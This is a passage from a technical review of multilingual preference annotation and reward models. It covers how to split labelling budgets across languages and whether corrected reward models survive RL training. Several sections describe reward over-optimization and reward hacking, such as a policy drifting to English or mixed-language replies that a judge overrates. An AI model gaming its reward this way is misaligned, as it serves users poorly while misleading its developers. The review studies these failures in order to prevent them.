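| Same money | 5,000 | 1,667 | 14.1% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
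| Lowest average error | 4,095 | 1,968 | 15.6% | 22.5% | 19.1% |

If labels cost three times as much in one language as in the other, the best split gives the cheaper language 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, times as many labels, while the expensive language still gets 59% of the money. This split lowers average error by less than a point compared with the simplest split, but it leaves a 7-point gap between the languages.

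If the developer instead wants to minimize the error in the worst-served language, the errors should be equal across languages, which makes n proportional to k² regardless of price. A language that is twice as hard then gets four times as many labels, compared with 1.6 times under the first formula.

The weights given to languages can affect the division of labels far more than annotation prices do. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists 692 million speakers of Hindi and 2.6 million of Konkani. If the two languages are otherwise alike, weighting them by speakers gives Hindi about 41 times as many labels as Konkani.

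### Labels that help other languages

The formula treats each language as separate, but a reward model that learns from Spanish pairs to prefer correct arithmetic will probably prefer it in Portuguese too. Suppose a label in one language is worth t labels in the other. The error in A is then k/√(n_A + t·n_B), and likewise for B. The table shows how many labels to buy in A for each one in B, at the same prices as before.

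| Value of a label in the other language (t) | Lowest average error | Lowest error in the worse language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 12.9 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Buy only A | 1 |
| 0.4 | Buy only A | Buy only A |

If t is above one third, spending three dollars on A labels helps B more than the one B label the same money would buy, so even a developer who cares only about the worse-served language should buy no B labels. A small change in t near one third can therefore greatly change the best way to split the budget, and t is rarely known.

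Some methods assume that preferences learned in one language transfer well to others. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) trains a reward model in one language and uses it to align a model in another, because human judgments in a new language are expensive to gather. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses no human labels outside English. It starts with a model trained by DPO on English preferences and treats the learned preferences as an implicit reward. The model writes answers in several languages, and the implicit reward scores them to create preference pairs for another round of DPO.

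*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* seems to support this, since its reward models usually did better when trained on English pairs than on the same pairs translated into the target language. Taken literally, that result puts t above 1, but none of the labels came from native speakers. Transfer also depends on what the label is about. An English label on a maths answer may help a judge of Japanese answers nearly as much as a Japanese label would, while an American's label on wedding gifts could make that judge worse.

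A developer can estimate transfer with a small experiment. *Representation Matters* (2021) used a formula in which the error on a group depends on the number of examples from that group and the total number of examples. It varied the ratio of two groups from 1:8 to 1:1, trained models on different amounts of data, and fitted the formula to the results. Doing the same with two languages would show how much the total number of labels helps a language beyond the effect of its own labels.

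### An even split and a greedy one

The oldest directly relevant experiment concerns answering questions rather than judging answers. In *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems*, Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues (2021) had 4,500 labelled examples for further training multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model that had already learned to find answers to questions in English passages. They scored the model by F1, which measures how well its answer overlaps with the correct one.

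| Labels bought | Average F1 outside English | Gap between best and worst language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 29.6 |
| 4,500 in one language | 72.3 | 17.1 |
| 1,500 in each of three languages | 74.5 | 18.6 |
| 500 in each language | 78.7 | 11.1 |

The even split had the highest average score and the smallest gap between languages. The fall in the gap from about 30 points to 11 overstates the benefit of splitting evenly, because the 30-point gap comes from buying no labels, and even the worst split cut it to about 19. However, the gaps for one and three languages are understated, because Debnath and colleagues averaged each language's score over seven experiments before measuring the gap, and languages that did badly in one experiment often did better in another.

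The three splits also used English training data translated into the other languages. Without the translated data, the even split had a lower average (76.7) but a smaller gap (8.1 points).

The even split did best because the first labels in a language help the most. Ten examples per language raised the average from 58.0 to 64.2, while going from 500 to 4,500 in every language added only about a point. Labels in other languages helped much less. Languages that received none of the 4,500 labels averaged 68.5 to 71.3, and a language needed only 50 labels of its own to reach 67.8. In this experiment t was therefore around 1% or 2%, far too low to justify buying labels only in the cheap language. Current models share much more between languages, so t is probably higher now.

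Debnath and colleagues estimate that their dataset, which has about 87,000 labelled examples in a handful of languages, could have covered at least 19 languages with 500 training examples in each. They expect an average F1 of about 78 across the 19, compared with 74 for the dataset as built.

For tagging names in Indian-language text, Khanuja and colleagues replaced the even split with a greedy rule. They first trained a separate model on each of seven languages and measured how its performance rose with more examples, both in that language and in nine others. The rule then adds one label at a time to the language with the largest estimated benefit. That benefit is the rise in performance across all ten languages, weighted by number of speakers, plus the fall in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every language does equally well.

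| Budget | Model | English only | Even split | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | XLM-R | 54.0 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| 1,000 | MuRIL | 60.4 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| 5,000 | XLM-R | 59.4 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | MuRIL | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| 10,000 | XLM-R | 59.0 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 10,000 | MuRIL | 70.5 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

Khanuja and colleagues, who weight performance by number of speakers, report that their method did better in five of the six cases. Compared with the even split, however, it scored higher in three, the same in one and lower in two, and the difference was never more than half a point. The method's own allocation was nearly even. With 5,000 labels for MuRIL, it gave Tamil 848, Hindi 761 and Urdu 484, although Hindi has nine times as many speakers as Tamil. Spreading 1,000 labels over the seven languages gave better results than using 10,000 in English.

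The Gini coefficient, used to measure inequality, could hardly have shown a difference between the methods. Khanuja and colleagues calculated it over 23 languages, 13 of which had no test data and apparently counted as zero. Perfect equality among the other ten would still give a coefficient of 0.57, and both splits scored between 0.58 and 0.59. The rule also estimates each language's benefit as if nobody had labelled anything in the others, so it doesn't account for Marathi labels repeating what a model has already learned from Hindi ones.

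Their fitted curves do help check the formula above, which assumes that error falls as k/√n. Error mostly fell as 1/n^a, with a between 0.1 and 0.6, whereas the formula sets a at 0.5. If a is 0.3, a language whose labels cost a third as much gets 2.3 times as many of them instead of 2.1, so the split isn't very sensitive to this assumption.

No comparable study of preference data seems to exist. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, came closest by spreading a fixed 50,000 preference pairs over one, five or 23 languages, which tested how many languages to cover but not how to divide labels unequally among them. Both older studies assumed that every label costs the same.

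### Writing answers or comparing them

A developer also has to decide how to divide native speakers' time between writing good answers for the policy to imitate (demonstrations) and comparing answers that models have written. Only the comparisons can train a reward model, but both can improve the policy.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on between 100 and 20,000 examples, divided in different proportions between demonstrations and preference pairs for DPO. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to increase the share of preference pairs as the budget grew. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, matched 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. Using no demonstrations hurt performance, especially in maths, where the untrained model often answered in a word or phrase and DPO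 alone didn't teach it to reason step by step. Using a small part of the budget, less than 10%, for demonstrations fixed this and raised performance by 15% to 20%.

The split between demonstrations and preference pairs does not have to be exact. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits performed within 10% of the best on most tasks. This share was generally larger for larger models and when demonstrations cost two to ten times as much as preference pairs. They suggest testing five splits on a small model from the same family and using the midpoint of the good range for the large one. This method came within 10% of the best performance in 97.1% of their cases.

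A 10% tolerance is generous, since a model that could reach 60% accuracy would pass with 54%. Wang, Verma and colleagues also left out budgets below 5,000 examples, where the results were noisy, but most languages in a multilingual project would have budgets that small. For example, $10,000 at $1.63 a label buys about 510 labels in each of 12 languages. If training on one language did little to improve the others, Raghavendra and colleagues' results would favour demonstrations in all 12. Neither team tested this, because neither varied the language.

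### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also save money through active learning, which means choosing pairs that will teach the reward model more. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, where the two answers have similar rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better answer wins. This is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.105 for a gap of 2 points, so a label on the tie gives about 2.4 times as much information. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses the next pair using running estimates of each answer's quality and the uncertainty in those estimates.

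Such a rule would probably move money automatically towards languages the reward model handles poorly, because the model should be less certain in them. But native speakers are most likely to disagree on near-ties, so each may need several raters. Like the cascade of judges described earlier, the rule would also miss mistakes that a judge makes with high confidence.

Active selection may not help when the labels come from real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active methods mostly with simulated human labels, on control tasks such as steering a robot hand. When it used labels from crowd workers, none of the active methods beat choosing pairs at random.

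The same calculation can include the choice of rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose the pair and the annotator together. With several languages, such a method could weigh a $0.83 label from India against a $2.50 label from Germany, accounting for each rater's reliability. It would still need some randomly chosen pairs in every language, because only those could reveal errors the judge is confident about.

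## What happens when a model is trained against the corrected reward

A correction that makes a judge more accurate on existing answers can still fail in training because of over-optimization, in which the judge's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. An error on one answer in a thousand barely lowers the judge's accuracy on a test set, but once the model being trained produces a kind of answer that the judge overrates, training leads it to produce more answers of that kind.

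### How a rare error takes over

Developers usually limit the damage by penalizing the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, write the goal of training as maximizing

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ).

Here r is the judge's score, π is the policy, π_ref is the policy before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this is

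π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

so an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Consider the judge from the earlier example, which scores an English reply to a Swahili prompt 0.5 points higher than an equally good Swahili reply. Suppose the starting policy replies in English once in a thousand times. Every Swahili reply deserves 1 point and gets it. An English reply gets 1.5 points, but it is worth nothing to a user who reads only Swahili.

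| Penalty strength (β) | Replies in English | Judge's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 1.48 | 0.04 |

With the weakest penalty, the judge's average score rises by almost half while nearly every answer becomes useless. These values of β are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

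Choosing the best of several answers is much safer than reinforcement learning. If the same judge picks the best of 16 answers, it can raise an answer's probability at most 16-fold, so the share of English replies would rise from 0.1% to no more than 1.6%. A reward model that does well at choosing among answers, as Wu and colleagues' penalized model did with 64, may still fail under reinforcement learning.

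A developer who notices the English replies can patch the reward by detecting each reply's language and giving the lowest possible score to any reply in the wrong language. This removes the incentive to answer in English, but it fixes only the error the developer noticed. If the judge also overrates Swahili answers with English phrases in them, and the language detector accepts those answers, the policy will drift towards mixed text instead.

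Each additional language gives the policy more chances to find an error in the judge. Suppose each language has an independent 5% chance that the judge overrates some kind of answer the policy can produce. The chance that this happens in at least one language is then 23% for a policy trained in five languages and 69% for one trained in 23. The true figure probably rises faster, because developers tend to add the languages with the least text last, and judges are often less accurate and more lenient in those. A bad habit learned in one language could also spread to others, since the same weights produce the answers in every language. If the judge rewards stock phrases in Hindi, the policy might start padding its Italian answers too.

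### The Aya run that got worse

Dang and colleagues may have seen this happen in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They used RLOO to train Cohere's Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages, against Cohere's general-purpose reward model. Most of their runs used 50,000 prompts, and the largest used 230,000, or 10,000 in each language. The largest run became significantly worse after half a pass through the data, while all the others were at their best at the end of training, after two passes.

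The published win rates don't show this because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. The largest run's best checkpoint won 53.4% of comparisons with the original Aya 23, about the same as the 54.0% for the 23-language run with 50,000 prompts.

Dang and colleagues say over-optimization may be the cause. They point out that prompts in low-resource languages can get past the safety training of language models, and that reward models probably have similar weaknesses because they usually start out as language models. The largest run combined all 23 languages with more prompts per language than any other run, so it may have encountered more of these weaknesses.

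The amount of training is another possible explanation. The largest run began to deteriorate after half a pass through its 230,000 prompts, or 115,000 prompts, while the smaller runs ended after two passes through 50,000, or 100,000. If the runs used the same batch size, the smaller ones stopped just before the point where the largest began to deteriorate. One of the smaller runs covered the same 23 languages and did not deteriorate, so the number of languages can't be the whole explanation. Any of the smaller runs might also have deteriorated with more training, including the one trained only on English. Running each of them for 230,000 prompts would show whether multilingual runs deteriorate sooner.

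The penalty may also have been too weak. The RLOO runs used a β of 0.01, although the lowest value in the search the paper describes was 0.05. DPO, with a β of 0.5, did not deteriorate on the 230,000 prompts, and its win rate was higher than with 50,000. But the two methods use β differently, and DPO can't discover new answers that the reward model overrates as training goes on, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from that of new answers found during training.

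To confirm over-optimization, the researchers would need to show that the reward model's scores were still rising when quality fell. GPT-4 Turbo judged quality, and it agreed with the reward model on an average of 87.3% of comparisons across the 23 languages. But those comparisons used answers from two other Cohere models, Command and Command R+, so they provide little evidence of how the two judges would differ on answers from late in the run. If GPT-4 Turbo overrates some of the same answers as the reward model, the real decline was larger than the one it detected.

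### Which accuracy predicts a good policy

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether that works. They built a benchmark, CARB, in which a reward model picks the best of four answers to a question about local knowledge, values, safety or idioms in one of ten cultures. They then trained a separate copy of the same 8B language model against each of 17 existing reward models, using GRPO and 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

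The policies answered three sets of questions about regional knowledge and culture. GPT-4o graded the open-ended answers from 1 to 10, and the multiple-choice questions had fixed answers. A reward model's accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality (r² above 0.6). Its accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%, and that relationship was not statistically significant.

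The contrast is real, but the published scores suggest it is smaller than this. One of the 17 reward models scored 31% on M-RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%, while the others scored between 60% and 92%. A score so far below chance often means that something went wrong in the test, such as a prompt in the wrong format. Yet the policy trained against this model was better than average. Without that reward model, the r² for M-RewardBench rises from 0.02 to about 0.35 on BLEnD and from 0.04 to about 0.23 on OMGEval, the two sets of open-ended questions. The r² for CARB stays near 0.66 on both.

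So CARB is still the better predictor, at least for questions like its own. M-RewardBench covers chat, safety, reasoning and translation, and might better predict performance on those. The correlation only compares the 17 trained policies with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them improved on the model they started from.

The same pattern appeared without any training, when Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 20 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. Across four language models and three tests, the rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 for CARB and from 0.02 to 0.41 for M-RewardBench.

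A correction that raises accuracy on CARB may not produce a better policy. Think-as-Locals, the paper's own method, trains a generative reward model to write out cultural criteria before it judges. This raises accuracy on CARB, but the training data included questions that the researchers had set aside while building CARB. The correlation between CARB accuracy and policy quality comes from reward models that were not trained on such questions. A reward model can get better at one kind of question without getting better at scoring the answers a policy writes in training. The researchers tested Think-as-Locals on benchmarks but did not train a policy with it.

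### A run in which the reward fell

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report a training run with the standard Qwen2.5-7B as the reward model, without cultural correction. They describe it as a classic case of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the intended task. The policy's average reward rose until about step 100 and then fell steeply, and its reward on a separate set of BLEnD questions fell too. The entropy of its answers, a measure of how random they are, dropped at first but rose steadily from about step 50.

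The policy collected less reward, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that it was exploiting a loophole that rewarded simple or random answers. Exploiting a loophole should have increased its reward.

| What happened | Judge's scores | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Training worked | Rise | Rises |
| Over-optimization | Rise | Falls |
| Training broke down | Fall | Probably falls |

The run fits the last row best. Its decline is real but probably isn't evidence that the policy exploited the judge's errors about culture.

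One possible cause of the rising entropy is the way GRPO scales rewards. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, two answers that score 0.71 and 0.69 produce the same adjustments, +1 and −1, as two that score 0.9 and 0.1. If a weak judge can't distinguish between several Arabic answers, their scores will differ only by noise, and GRPO will turn that noise into full-sized updates. Many such updates could make the policy's answers more random. Reading answers from late in the run would help show whether this happened or the policy found a loophole, because a loophole usually leaves a visible pattern, such as the same phrase in every answer. The researchers didn't repeat the run with a corrected reward model, which might have given less noisy scores.

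### A policy trained with MENLO's judge

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a policy against a corrected judge and had people assess the result. The judge was the small Qwen3-4B model they had trained on native speakers' grades, and the policy was another copy of Qwen3-4B. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts. The judge graded the answers in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average grade across its pairs. Grading every possible pair would take 28 comparisons per prompt.

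The researchers left localized factuality out of both the training and the test because their judges graded it poorly. This is a sensible precaution, since a policy trained on grades that are often wrong would learn the errors. But as a result, the study doesn't show whether the policy became more or less accurate about local facts.

Human raters compared the policy before and after training in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese. Three LLM judges did the same in all 47 varieties.

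| Judge | Varieties | Wins after training | Losses | Average grade before | Average grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 10 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 3.31 | 3.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | 3.36 | 4.22 |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on MENLO | 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | 3.01 | 3.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5% | 21.9% | 3.44 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | 3.21 | 4.37 |

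People preferred the trained policy by 20 percentage points. The ten languages probably had about 300 test prompts in total, so a margin this large is unlikely to be chance. However, people's grades rose by only 0.36 points, less than half the 0.86-point rise in the Llama 4 Scout judge's grades for the same languages.

In the two rows for the ten languages, the judge's average grade was within 0.05 points of the human one before training and 0.55 points too high afterward. The judge was accurate on average for ordinary answers, but it overrated answers from a policy trained to score well with a similar judge. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that LLM judges reward a caricature of native style. Llama 4 Scout had learned from the same human grades as the reward model, so the two may share errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gain across the 47 varieties was even larger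 when graded by GPT-4.1, which had no such training.

This may be an early stage of over-optimization, but it isn't full over-optimization, since people also thought the answers had improved. If the judge's grades kept rising with further training while people's grades levelled off and then fell, the policy would have passed its best point. The policy was measured only once before and once after training, so it's impossible to tell how close it was to that point.

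The human check also left out the languages where the judge is most likely to be weak, because the researchers chose ten better-resourced languages for which they could find qualified raters. For Swahili and the other unchecked languages, the only evidence comes from LLM judges, which overstated the gain in the ten languages that people checked.

The researchers compared the trained model with Qwen3-4B before any reinforcement learning, not with a copy trained against the original judge, which had never seen native speakers' grades. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the correction helped. Training on those grades had raised the judge's accuracy by only about 3 points, so the original judge might have produced a policy nearly as good.

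### A policy trained with MR3

Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, used DPO to train a 30B version of Qwen3 with a generative reward model that had learned from examples in 72 languages. For comparison, they trained another copy with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, a much larger reward model whose training data covered 13 languages.

The table shows four of their tests. For the win rates, GPT-4.1-mini compared the policy's answers to difficult user requests with its own. INCLUDE contains exam questions on regional knowledge in 44 languages, and MT-AIME2024 contains competition maths problems in 55.

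| Policy | Win rate in English | Win rate, 23 languages | INCLUDE | MT-AIME2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 49.1% | 39.1% | 65.0% | 60.8% |
| DPO with Nemotron | 56.2% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| DPO with MR3 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 65.9% |

Both reward models improved the policy on every test shown here. The gains on exam questions and maths are the most convincing because those tests have answer keys. The win rates depend on a judge that compared each policy's answers with its own. The judge's answer always came first, which usually helps. This setup probably lowered all three policies' win rates but should matter less for the differences between them.

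Training against MR3 produced the better policy for questions with known answers, while training against Nemotron produced the better one for open-ended requests outside English. Nemotron's policy had the higher overall win rate, 47.0% against 45.2%, a small difference but larger than the margins of error. MR3, however, was about 10 points more accurate than Nemotron on the multilingual judge test MM-Eval. HelpSteer3's two reward models showed a similar reversal. Assuming the overall figure weights languages equally, training against MR3 raised the win rate by about 6 points outside English and 8 in English, while training against Nemotron raised it by about 8 and 7. So MR3, which was built for 72 languages, helped English at least as much as the rest.

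The MR3 study also lacked a comparison policy trained with Qwen3-14B, the uncorrected model that MR3 started from, which would have shown what the multilingual training added. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated MR3's rubrics and reasoning, but not the answers of the policy it trained. DPO is also a less demanding test, because the policy gets no feedback on its new answers and so can't learn which ones MR3 would overrate.

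### Staying fluent under a disfluent judge

Samuel and colleagues arranged the training so that one of the judge's faults would do little harm, instead of correcting the judge. They focused on fluency in Norwegian Bokmål. Developers who lack native examples often fine-tune on machine translations, and the model then picks up translationese.

They started with NorMistral 11B, which had already learned Norwegian from native text, and trained it for one pass on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer users. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in Norwegian. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 128 translated prompts, and the judge graded all 1,024 using an English reference answer. The judge was Mistral Nemo 12B, an LLM from the same family, which isn't fluent in Norwegian. Its instructions covered qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness,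 but not fluency.

The policy trained only on text it had written itself, never on translated answers, and most of that text was fluent from the start. A judge that ignores fluency will pick among fluent answers for other reasons, so the policy has little to gain from writing worse Norwegian. The penalty for moving away from the original model also helps. Samuel and colleagues calculated it over the whole vocabulary at each word, not just for the word the policy had chosen, which gives a less noisy estimate with almost no extra computation.

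For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on a machine translation of the full dataset, including the answers. Five native speakers compared the two models' answers for fluency and preferred those from the model trained with reinforcement learning 67.5% of the time. That model also did better than Mistral Nemo, the judge, so it can't simply have copied the judge's fluency. The researchers report that even small amounts of translated text in training did damage.

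This is good evidence about fluency, but it doesn't show that the policy's answers were more correct or more appropriate in Norway, because the speakers were asked about fluency. The 67.5% also doesn't measure how much fluency, if any, the policy lost during reinforcement learning, because the comparison was with a method that the researchers expected to do badly.

The method relies on the judge being indifferent to the fault. A judge that prefers translationese would pick the least natural of the eight answers at each step, and the policy would move toward translationese, though more slowly than if it had trained on translations. The same problem arises with cultural norms. If a policy usually recommends cash in an envelope for a Japanese wedding but sometimes recommends the couple's registry, a judge with American norms will reward the registry until the policy recommends it most of the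 time. Training on the policy's own answers doesn't prevent this, because some of them already give the wrong recommendation.

The method also needs a model that already writes the language well. Researchers had trained several models on Norwegian, which has only about five million speakers, but many languages with more speakers have none.

### The comparison that is missing

The table groups these experiments by whether the reward was corrected, how the training worked and who judged the result. A reward counts as "corrected" here if its judge was trained on data in many languages or on native speakers' grades to improve its judgments outside English.

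| Experiment | Reward corrected? | Training | Who judged the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23, largest run | No | Online (RLOO) | GPT-4 Turbo | Got worse after half a pass |
| CARB, 17 reward models | No | Online (GRPO) | GPT-4o and answer keys | Accuracy on CARB predicted policy quality |
| CARB, "reward hacking" run | No | Online (GRPO) | Automatic reward scores | Reward fell after about step 100 |
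| MENLO | Yes | Online (GRPO) | Native speakers in 10 languages, LLM judges in 47 | 55.7% wins, 35.2% losses |
| MR3 | Yes | Offline (DPO) | GPT-4.1-mini and answer keys | Win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2% |
| Norwegian | No | Online, similar to GRPO | Five native speakers, fluency only | Preferred in 67.5% of comparisons |

Only MENLO combines a corrected reward, online training and native speakers, but it has no policy trained against the uncorrected reward. As a result, none of the six measures what the correction contributed.

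The missing experiment would train two copies of one policy with the same prompts and settings, one against the original reward model and the other against the corrected one. Training would continue well past the point where quality usually peaks, and the researchers would save both policies at several stages. At each stage, native speakers would compare the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them, and the researchers would record both reward models' scores. If native speakers prefer the corrected policy's answers throughout, the benefit of the correction has survived training. If they prefer them early on but stop doing so while the corrected reward model's scores keep rising, the policy has learned to exploit errors that the correction missed. If the two policies are level from the start, the more accurate reward model made no difference to what the policy learned.

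The choice of languages matters as much as the length of training. The languages should include some in which the judge is weak, such as Swahili. Some prompts should depend on local customs, such as requests for wedding advice, because a policy can get worse at these while improving at chat in every language. The policy should also be free to answer in the wrong language or mix languages, because a language offset can do harm only when the policy is able to do so.

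This would be fairly cheap with MENLO's data and judge. The policy has only 4B parameters and the original judge is the public Qwen3-4B, so the extra training run is small. Most of the cost would be for raters. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% probability takes about 800 comparisons per language at each stage. Five languages and three stages would cost about $20,000, with one rater per comparison and the $1.63 per label that Ayad and colleagues paid.
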